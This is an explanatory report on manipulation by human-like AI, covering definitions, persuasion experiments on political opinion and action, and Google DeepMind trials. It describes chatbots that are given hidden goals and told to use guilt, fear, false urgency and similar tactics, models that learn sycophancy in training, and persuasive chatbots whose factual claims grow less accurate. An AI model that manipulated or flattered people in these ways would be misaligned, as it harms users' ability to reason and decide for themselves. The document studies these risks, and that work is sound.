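# Manipulation by human-like AI: effects on trust, democratic debate and consumers, and the policy response

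## What is manipulation by AI, and what makes it human-like?

Manipulation by artificial intelligence (AI) occurs when an AI system, or someone using one, influences people's beliefs or actions by bypassing or weakening their capacity to reason. For example, a chatbot might make a customer feel guilty for leaving a website, or a criminal might use AI to imitate a relative's voice and ask for money over the telephone. Philosophers and lawyers studied manipulation between people long before software could converse, write, sound or look enough like a person for people to respond to it as one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes possible harms ranging from criminals tricking individuals out of money to a general loss of trust in sources of information.

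Most human-like AI text comes from large language models. Developers train these models to predict the next word in a vast body of human writing. Tarsney (2024) notes in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that a model can also pick up facts and learn to simulate some human reasoning in the process. Further training, called post-training, shapes how the model behaves, for instance by using people's ratings of its answers to make it more helpful. A business that builds a product on the model adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes the conversation and that the user normally does not see. The same model can therefore act as a tutor in one product and a sales assistant in another. Related techniques produce pictures and sound. A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, audio recording or video that shows a real person doing or saying something they did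 not do or say. A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice.

### Kinds of influence

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), by a team largely from Google DeepMind, sets out a vocabulary for the subject. It distinguishes persuasion, which a person can in principle resist, from two other kinds of influence, coercion and exploitation of someone's circumstances. It then divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation, and treats deception as a special case of manipulation. Nudging comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's work on how the way options are presented affects what people choose. In the table, a tired woman asks a shop's chatbot for advice, and the chatbot recommends iron tablets.

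| Form of influence | Meaning | The chatbot and the iron tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Any effect on what someone believes or does | The reply mentions the tablets, and she begins to think about buying them |
| Rational persuasion | Changing someone's mind with relevant facts and reasons that the person can examine | The reply explains that iron helps people with a deficiency, recommends a blood test first and lists side effects |
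| Manipulation | Influence that bypasses or weakens the capacity to reason | The reply tells her that a mother who cared about her children would not hesitate |
| Deception | Deliberately causing a false belief | The reply cites a clinical trial that never took place |
| Coercion | Pressure that leaves no acceptable alternative | The chatbot blocks the renewal of a prescription she depends on until she buys |
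| Nudging | Arranging a choice to favour one option while leaving the others open | The tablets appear in her basket by default, and one click removes them |

Manipulation is hard to define. Robert Noggle's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), groups most theories under trickery, pressure or bypassing reason. An influential version of the bypassing theory holds that manipulation is hidden. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as covert influence that targets weaknesses in how people make decisions. That definition fits the invented trial but fits the remark about the children badly, because the woman can see what the remark is for.

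Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds the example of a subscription so tiresome to cancel that customers give up, even though they know what the company is doing. Klenk also sees a practical problem with the theory that manipulation must be hidden. If it were true, exposing manipulation would end it, and responsibility would shift from the manipulator to the victim, who would be expected to resist. Anyone who expects a label on a chatbot to stop manipulation is assuming something like this theory.

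Trickery theories focus on what happens in the target's mind, such as a false belief or guilt out of proportion to anything she has done. These theories, in turn, don't easily account for nagging or threats to withdraw affection, which need not mislead anyone. Pressure theories account for those cases better. El-Sayed and colleagues respond with a broad definition, under which an output is manipulative if it is likely to change a person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, does so by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, and is likely to damage the person's decision-making in the process.

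The last condition matters because emotion alone does not make a message manipulative. Graphic warnings about smoking arouse fear, but the fear is justified because smoking is dangerous. Alarm would also be justified if the woman's blood test showed a severe deficiency. Nudges raise a similar difficulty. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate. The surgeon has to put one figure first, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on when a deliberate choice of wording becomes manipulation. Real conversations also mix the categories. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who gives sound evidence for exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session.

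### Process harm and outcome harm

Process harm is the wrong in how someone exerts influence, and outcome harm is the damage that follows if the influence succeeds. Either can occur without the other. If the chatbot uses guilt to get the woman to take iron tablets, and she turns out to have been short of iron, she is better off even though the chatbot bypassed her judgment. If it gives her accurate evidence instead, but she has an undiagnosed disorder that makes her body store too much iron, the tablets may injure her even though nobody manipulated her.

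Some philosophers doubt that the process of manipulation is a harm in itself. Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people can still choose, and that manipulation is a common and often valuable part of life, including courtship. Sophie Gibert holds that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. But when a friend manipulates someone for their own good, many people would still say that an honest method, if available, would have been better. This is hard to explain if only results matter.

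Regulators and laboratories have reason to weigh the two harms differently. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The threshold makes sense because a ban on every appeal to a mental shortcut would cover a great deal of ordinary advertising.

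A laboratory testing a model before release can read the model's messages, but it has no customers yet whose outcomes it could count, and it cannot ethically inflict serious harm on volunteers. Outcomes also vary from person to person. El-Sayed and colleagues mention a system that persuades users to track calories, which may help one person but endanger another who is already underweight.

Akbulut and colleagues measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) separately from how much people's beliefs or actions change as a result (efficacy). In their experiments at Google DeepMind, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy.

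### Why people respond to machines socially

People who know that a chatbot is software still thank it and confide in it. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, explains this using the concept of an affordance, a relation between an object and its user that makes some action natural, such as sitting on a chair. Coherent, responsive language makes it natural to treat its source as someone with intentions. Conversation triggers people's ordinary habits of interpretation, so they respond this way even if they don't believe the system is conscious.

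El-Sayed and colleagues collected research on the features that strengthen the effect, much of it older than today's chatbots:

- **Fluent dialogue.** Words such as "I" and "me" imply an inner life behind the sentences.
- **A persona.** A human name, or a role such as tutor, makes a chatbot seem more like a person.
- **Memory.** A system that retains what a user told it earlier can tailor its replies, and it seems to pursue goals over time.
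- **Expressed sympathy.** Simulated empathy encourages users to look past the task and treat the system as a social partner.
- **Praise.** B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass reported in 1997 that, under some conditions, people who received flattery from a computer viewed the interaction more favourably.

Liking matters because people agree more readily to requests from people they like, a finding popularised by the psychologist Robert Cialdini. There is less evidence that liking a machine makes people do what it asks. Many of the studies in the collection measured enjoyment, rapport or a sense of connection, but not decisions. One that went further, by Kim-Pong Tam in 2015, found that appeals with human traits were particularly effective on people seeking social connection.

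A familiar voice works by another mechanism. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026), an account of AI-assisted fraud, observes that people treat a voice or face they know as proof of identity. A clone of a daughter's voice doesn't have to win trust, because it exploits the trust the real daughter has earned. *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, likewise distinguishes misleading content, including deepfakes, from the mistake of taking a chatbot for a friend or therapist.

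None of these features is manipulation by itself. A chatbot with a face and a name can present sound arguments for taking the train. But El-Sayed and colleagues see some process harm whenever a system creates a false impression of being human, and a risk of deception whenever it appears to have feelings, which they believe AI systems lack.

### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

On the traditional view, only a being with intentions can manipulate. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, describes Noggle's account as concerning an agent who intentionally influences another's attitudes. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, also lists an intention to change the target's decision as a component of manipulation. Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, sets a related requirement for deception,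 the capacity to produce false beliefs in others to achieve one's own goals.

The best argument for the requirement is that without it, accidental influence would count as manipulation. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a Cardiff University blog post by philosophers who ultimately reject the requirement, gives the example of Daniel, who is three months sober. He sees a stranger who resembles a former partner he used to drink with, and a strong craving bypasses his judgment. The stranger has influenced him but clearly has not manipulated him.

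In a contrasting case from the same post, an engineer builds an algorithm to recommend videos that will interest people, using viewing time as the measure. The algorithm ends up showing extremist propaganda and gun advertisements because viewers keep watching, whether they are sympathetic or horrified. The engineer did not intend this, and the algorithm has no intentions, yet viewers seem to have been manipulated.

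To distinguish propaganda from Daniel's case, the philosophers propose a second condition. The influence must bypass rational decision-making, and its tendency to do so must help explain why it is there. Propaganda fills the screen because it holds viewers in this way, but the effect of the stranger's face on Daniel does not explain why the face looks as it does. A shop's chatbot would meet both conditions if training on sales figures had made guilt-inducing replies more frequent, even if nobody at the shop had ever thought of using guilt.

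Klenk's 2024 paper reaches a similar result by asking why a particular means of influence was chosen. On this account, influence is manipulative when it aims at an effect and the method was not chosen in order to show people good reasons. This "indifference" can belong to a person or to the function of a piece of software. However, the account seems broad. An accurate price comparison that a shop keeps on its website only because it increases sales would count as manipulative on this account, but not under the two-condition test.

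Tarsney avoids the argument about machine minds by proposing a standard based on effects, since a system that can talk consumers into buying a harmful product is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. Tarsney would call a statement deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, with all the relevant information and enough time to think, and manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse under those conditions. Researchers could test this, at least roughly, by giving people the information and the time.

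Auditors face the same problem in practice. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, judges deception by comparing a chatbot's statements with documents and other reference material, on the ground that a transcript does not reveal intent. Under both standards, an honest mistake and a deliberate falsehood can receive the same verdict.

For measuring and preventing harm, the case against requiring intention is stronger than the case for it, because the requirement would exclude the sales chatbot no matter how many customers it misled. Intention still matters for blame and punishment, but even there the law need not treat software as a person. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts can give legal weight to an artificial agent's actions without granting it personhood, and still hold people responsible.

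### Three routes to harm

The dispute over intention becomes more tractable once one asks where a misleading message started.

**Misuse by outsiders** occurs when someone uses a language model, deepfake or voice clone for a dishonest purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions criminals who extract money or sensitive information and political actors who spread extremist views. The intention is human, and existing law often applies. Tarsney notes that prosecutors can treat scammers who generate fraudulent emails with a language model exactly as if they had written the emails themselves.

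**Steering by design** is when a company builds its product to push users towards what benefits the company. Older websites did this with dark patterns, design choices that lead users to do things they would not have chosen freely. Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) argue in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* that generative AI moves this influence from visible buttons into default settings, automated suggestions and the conversation itself, where people find it harder to notice and easier to accept. They also draw on the media scholar Simone Natale's idea that users take some part in their own deception.

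A model may learn manipulative behaviour in training that nobody asked for. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) lists training a system to imitate human data as one of several settings in which this can happen. Post-training can add to the problem. If the people who rate answers prefer agreement, the model may learn sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

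The last two routes overlap. Klenk describes businesses that let software test rival versions of a web page and automatically adopt whichever sells most. The winning version may contain a dark pattern that no employee designed or even looked at. Although the software found this way to increase sales, the company set that goal and was the only one that could have checked the page before customers saw it.

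### What changes with scale

A human canvasser or fraudster holds one conversation at a time, and each takes as much labour as the last. A language model can hold millions at once, and each additional one needs only computing time. Schemes that would not have covered a caller's wages can therefore become profitable. A trick that works on one person in 10,000 would catch a thousand people over ten million conversations. Tarsney warns that models can also simulate large numbers of people on social media, giving a false picture of public opinion that no single persuasive message could create.

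Tailoring a message to one person used to be expensive, and it need not be harmful. Someone with a history of burnout is better served by reasons for taking a break that take that history into account. But a manipulator can use the same kind of knowledge to appeal to an anxious person's fears. El-Sayed and colleagues add that a chatbot can adjust its approach after every reply and influence someone gradually over a long period. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much personalisation adds to persuasion.

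Scale also weakens the case for tolerating mild deception. A car manufacturer may advertise a safety award and omit that a competitor won a more credible one. Tarsney argues that society tolerates this because people have learned to discount such claims and because persuaders and their audiences have roughly equal abilities. Both conditions may fail for a system that produces personal messages in unlimited quantity. Rival persuaders also may not cancel each other out, since one political party might get a better model a few months before its opponents.

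Supervision does not increase with the number of conversations a chatbot has. A shop manager may overhear a sales assistant bullying a customer, but nobody reads most of what a chatbot writes. Its operator may not discover manipulative behaviour until someone searches the records or a customer complains.

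## How far can a chatbot change political opinions, and what makes it persuasive?

Political campaigns usually change few votes. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Chatbots have had larger effects on opinion in experiments where people have dedicated conversations with them about politics. But in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot covertly insert its arguments into people's everyday use for eight weeks and found almost no effect.

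### The largest experiments

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest experiments on the subject, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which *Science* published in December 2025. Several of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The team recruited British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then talked with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to persuade them of a particular position on one of 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the statement again, and the persuasive effect was the difference between the groups' average ratings.

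In the three experiments, 42,357 people took part a total of 76,977 times. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking with a chatbot changed opinions more than reading a message it had written. A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved readers' opinions by 6.1 points, and the effect of a conversation with the same model was 2.9 points larger. For GPT-4.5, a larger model, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points, and the effect of a conversation was 3.6 points larger. One month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

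A smaller American study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), had found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The two studies may disagree because an advantage of three points is easy to miss without a very large sample.

### Model size, training and instructions

The researchers varied the model, its post-training, its instructions and the information it had about the participant. They reported that post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51% and instructions by up to 27%. These are percentage increases in an effect of several points, so the table gives the average gains in points on the 100-point scale.

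| Change | Average gain | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Selecting persuasive replies, in freely available models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Selecting persuasive replies, in commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |

Larger models were reliably more persuasive when the researchers gave all of them the same post-training. Size was a poor predictor of persuasiveness among commercial models, which each company trains in its own way. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people's opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok-3, both thought to be considerably larger. The March 2025 version also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. The researchers estimate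 that even a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points.

The most successful form of post-training used a reward model, a second model that the researchers trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the other person's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations made no clear difference to its persuasiveness. Commercial models gained less from the reward model, perhaps because their drafts were so similar that choosing among them made little difference.

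The reward model matters most because it lets more people build a persuasive chatbot. In their July 2025 preprint, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report that it raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download and alter such a model, so a commercial developer's safeguards would not stop them from using it to persuade people.

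### Why facts persuade

The researchers also randomly assigned each conversation one of eight sets of instructions. One simply told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Others described techniques from research on human persuasion, such as storytelling or moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's own moral values. The most persuasive instruction, to supply plenty of facts and evidence, moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing, both did worse than the plain instruction.

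Chatbots tended to be more persuasive when they made more checkable claims. Under the facts-and-evidence instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between all the versions tested. But instructions change more than the number of claims, so this is weaker evidence of cause than the comparison between the instructions themselves.

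There are several possible reasons why quantity works. Each claim may add a little to the case, or a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person cares about. People may also treat the number of arguments as a sign of their quality, since nobody can properly examine 25 claims in nine minutes. If so, a stream of facts can persuade partly through a mental shortcut, and less through reasoning than it seems.

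### The trade-off with accuracy

The researchers extracted 466,769 claims from the conversations and used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check them. Its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84). It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than inaccurate, but accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. With the facts-and-evidence instruction, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In one experiment, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56%. Reward modelling reduced the accuracy of the freely available models by about two percentage points.

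The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people's opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who disagreed at the start. In their conversations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

The false claims do not seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A plausible explanation for the inaccuracy is that a model pushed to produce more and more facts runs short of accurate ones.

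That is only partly reassuring, because listeners do not seem to notice false claims. In later experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and whether people thought the persuader had made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. A campaign that wanted to persuade would therefore gain little from lying on purpose or from checking what its chatbot said.

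### Does it help to know the person?

Researchers disagree about whether personalisation makes messages more persuasive. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write short messages to suit readers' psychological profiles. These messages were more persuasive than ones that did not match the reader's profile. The topics included consumer products as well as political appeals.

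In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalizing the model's arguments. They gave the model the participant's initial rating and reasons, trained models on conversations that included personal details such as age and party, and gave those details to the reward model. Personalization increased persuasion by 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than one point.

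The findings probably conflict partly because the formats differ. Without a psychological profile, the writer of a short message has to guess what will appeal to the reader. In a conversation, the participant raises objections and the chatbot answers them, so even the "unpersonalised" version does some tailoring.

The information may also have been the wrong kind. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, cite research in which models represented the opinions of American demographic groups poorly, even when told to play a member of the group. Knowing someone's age and party is little help to a model that misjudges what such people think. Tailoring also helps only to the extent that different people respond to different arguments, and the *Science* results suggest that people varied rather little in this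 respect, at least on policy. A modest study could also miss or exaggerate an effect of half a point.

### Elections in the United States, Canada and Poland

People often hold policy opinions loosely, but their choice between presidential candidates should be harder to change. Lin and colleagues tested this in a December 2025 *Nature* paper. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The researchers instructed the chatbot to be respectful and factual, and to tailor its arguments to the participant's stated political preferences. Participants marked their own position on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump).

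The conversations moved people two or three points on average. Likely Trump voters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points, about four times the effect of typical political advertisements, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). David Rand, one of the paper's senior authors, told Scientific American that a couple of points was "not a huge effect". When the team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, voters who had opposed the chatbot's candidate moved about 10 points.

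The team also asked 501 people in Massachusetts about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Their opinions shifted by about 10 to 23 points, depending on the group. Presumably, most voters had thought less about psychedelics than about Trump, so the chatbot could tell them more that they didn't know. In the presidential experiment, about a third of the effect remained after 41 days.

Lin and colleagues also found that chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policy rather than personality, and when they offered facts. Their evidence on facts is weaker than that of the *Science* experiments, because the team looked for patterns in what the chatbots happened to write and because, as the referees noted in the journal's *Peer Review File*, the chatbots had already been told to be polite and factual.

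In all three countries, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones, even though both had instructions to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know". The result depends on what counts as a factual claim. One referee asked whether the statement that Trump managed the COVID-19 pandemic effectively could be fact-checked or was simply an opinion.

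### What a point on the scale means

An average shift of 3.9 points does not show how many voters changed sides. If every likely Trump voter moved from 90 to about 86, all of them would still prefer Trump. If one in ten moved 39 points and the rest did not move, the average would be the same, but some would probably have crossed the scale's midpoint of 50. A referee therefore asked Lin and colleagues to look separately at participants who crossed it.

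The middle of the scale is also ambiguous. Vargiu and Nai, who also refereed the paper, pointed out that a score of 50 might mean liking both candidates equally, disliking both equally or not caring. A rating given straight after a conversation also doesn't show how someone will vote. The *Science* experiments used a similar scale, so their "percentage points" also describe average strength of agreement, not the share of people who changed their minds.

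### AI against human persuaders

A fair test of a chatbot's persuasiveness compares it with a person who is trying hard to persuade. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) did this with an online quiz in which either a model or a person with a cash incentive tried to steer players towards right or wrong answers. The model was more successful in both directions.

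But ordinary online workers are not professional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues tested several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against progressively stronger opponents on British policy issues. The table gives each group's effect on the 100-point scale, relative to a conversation about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Preparation and reward | Shift | AI's lead |
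|---|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the best tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice and prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the issues and £140 an hour | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Eight hours of paid research on issues they chose | 8.3 | 4.6 |
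| 43 of those debaters after coaching | Eight more hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the experiments with online workers and debaters, no individual human was more persuasive than the AI was on average. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

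The advantage seems to come from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. People's sense of having learned something also fell more than their enjoyment of the conversation did, which supports the earlier finding about facts. Because speed mattered, the contest is a limited guide to spoken debate, where an AI cannot deliver hundreds of words in a second.

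Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive of those they tested and Grok the least.

Most of the effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

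### Correcting false beliefs

The same persuasive ability can correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. A chatbot then answered that evidence point by point. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had thought that facts could not change such beliefs because the beliefs served emotional needs.

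Later studies have supported the result. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations also worked when participants believed they were talking to a human. Velez and colleagues cite a November 2026 estimate, pooled from nine trials, that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average, which lets researchers compare studies that use different scales.

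However, the method can also be used to promote false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. Whether a chatbot corrects an error or spreads one depends on what its operator tells it to argue and how accurate its claims are.

### From opinions to actions

Campaigns usually want people to act, for example by voting or donating. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required a name and email address on a separate website. Conversations with the models raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

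The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The two effects were almost uncorrelated (0.05) across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. In the second experiment, concentrating on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Letting the model mix techniques, including emotional appeals and concrete plans for acting, raised it by 23.7 points.

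Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who did. A chatbot could therefore help a campaign by getting its supporters to act, even if it converted no opponents. But signing a petition takes little effort, and the experiments did not test anything as demanding as going out to vote.

### Do paid participants overstate the effect?

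All these experiments offered people money to talk with a chatbot, and participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Voters outside an experiment can simply close the chat, and they also hear from the other side.

The researchers can answer part of this objection. In the *Science* experiments, participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they continued for seven on average. Weighting the sample to match the British population by age, sex and education made no real difference. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite evidence that effects among online workers track those in representative samples, so the ranking of techniques should hold even if the absolute size of their effects does not. People who were merely giving the answers they thought researchers wanted would be unlikely to show an effect months later.

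Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows people would have such a conversation without being paid. To test this directly, Velez and colleagues built a chatbot app with web search, voice and other standard features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into groups. For some, the chatbot began to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. The others used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, and some of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

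The eight-week covert campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. The researchers also treated one survey question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a referendum. The open conversation shifted the result by 21 percentage points, while the covert campaign shifted it by one point, too little to distinguish from no effect.

Payment cannot explain this gap, because both groups came from the same paid volunteers. The groups differed in whether a sustained argument took place. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention. When it raised the subject, it typically used 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even among users who received its arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities to bring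 it up were no more persuaded than the rest.

Timing explains part of the tenfold difference, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while most covert mentions were days or weeks old. If the open effect faded as quickly as GPT-4o's did in the *Science* experiments, about 0.14 would remain after a month, roughly four times the covert effect. This comparison across different studies is rough, but it suggests that the gap would narrow but not close.

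The field experiment may overstate what covert persuasion can do. The researchers chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views, paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week and added prompts that encouraged talk about the economy. But they also told the chatbot to be restrained and did not use post-training to make it more persuasive. A company could use stronger methods, but users might notice. Users found even the restrained version slightly more biased than the ordinary chatbot and were less willing to keep using it.

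A covert persuader has to wait for a long conversation, but people who ask a chatbot about politics start one themselves. Velez and colleagues expect these to be mostly people who already follow politics closely, whose opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

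## Do manipulative tactics make a chatbot more influential?

Most of the chatbots in the experiments on political opinion argued for a position with facts, but a chatbot can also use guilt, fear or false urgency. In trials with human participants, chatbots with a hidden goal have changed many people's choices. Telling the chatbots to use manipulative tactics has had a smaller and inconsistent additional effect. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the largest of these trials, using the company's own Gemini 3 Pro model.

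### How the Google DeepMind experiments worked

The team ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants first rated their view or preference on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then talked with a chatbot that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to pursue it with particular manipulative tactics. Another third talked with a chatbot that had the same kind of goal but was not told to use the tactics, and was told not to invent information or deceive the participant. The rest turned over cards that favoured one side instead of talking with a chatbot.

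Conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then rated their view again and received two offers. They could accept one by agreeing in principle and the other by giving up some or all of a small cash bonus.

| Subject | What participants judged | Agreement in principle | Giving up bonus money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | A national policy, such as a single minimum wage for India | Signing a petition | Donating to a campaign group |
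| Finance | How to divide a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one | Talking to a financial adviser | Investing the bonus in the chosen plan |
| Health | Two supplements, one stronger but with more risk of side effects | Talking to a health adviser | Buying a trial of the chosen supplement |

A belief counted as strengthened if a participant who started out neutral or on the favoured side moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale. If the favoured side was opposition to a policy, for example, someone who started at 40 had to finish at 20 or below. A belief counted as reversed if a participant who started on the other side crossed the midpoint of 50. Each participant could count towards only one of these measures.

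To measure propensity, a second language model read the chatbot's replies in the policy experiments and looked for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear that exaggerate a danger or invent one
- othering and maligning, which means blaming or running down an outside group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user, such as the news media
- making users doubt their own memory or judgment
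- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

### What the experiments found

The study compares the groups using odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 out of 100 people change their minds after reading cards and 50 out of 100 after talking with a chatbot. The odds are 20 to 80 (0.25) for the cards and 50 to 50 (1) for the chatbot, so the odds ratio is 4, even though only two and a half times as many people changed their minds.

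The table shows the share of participants with each outcome, followed by the odds ratio relative to the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
| Policy: belief reversed | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Policy: petition | 34% | 39% (1.25) | 40% (1.34) |
| Policy: donation | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
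| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| Finance: belief reversed | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Finance: adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
| Finance: bonus invested | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) |
| Health: belief reversed | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |
| Health: adviser | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
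| Health: trial bought | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

The chatbots usually did better than the cards, most of all in finance. The gap in finance was large partly because the cards were weak there. The chatbot instructed to manipulate strengthened the beliefs of 49% of finance participants, a smaller share than in policy or health, but the odds ratio was high because the cards strengthened the beliefs of only 17%. No group talked with a neutral chatbot, and conversations can persuade more than written messages even without manipulation, so the chatbots' advantage over the cards does not show that manipulation worked.

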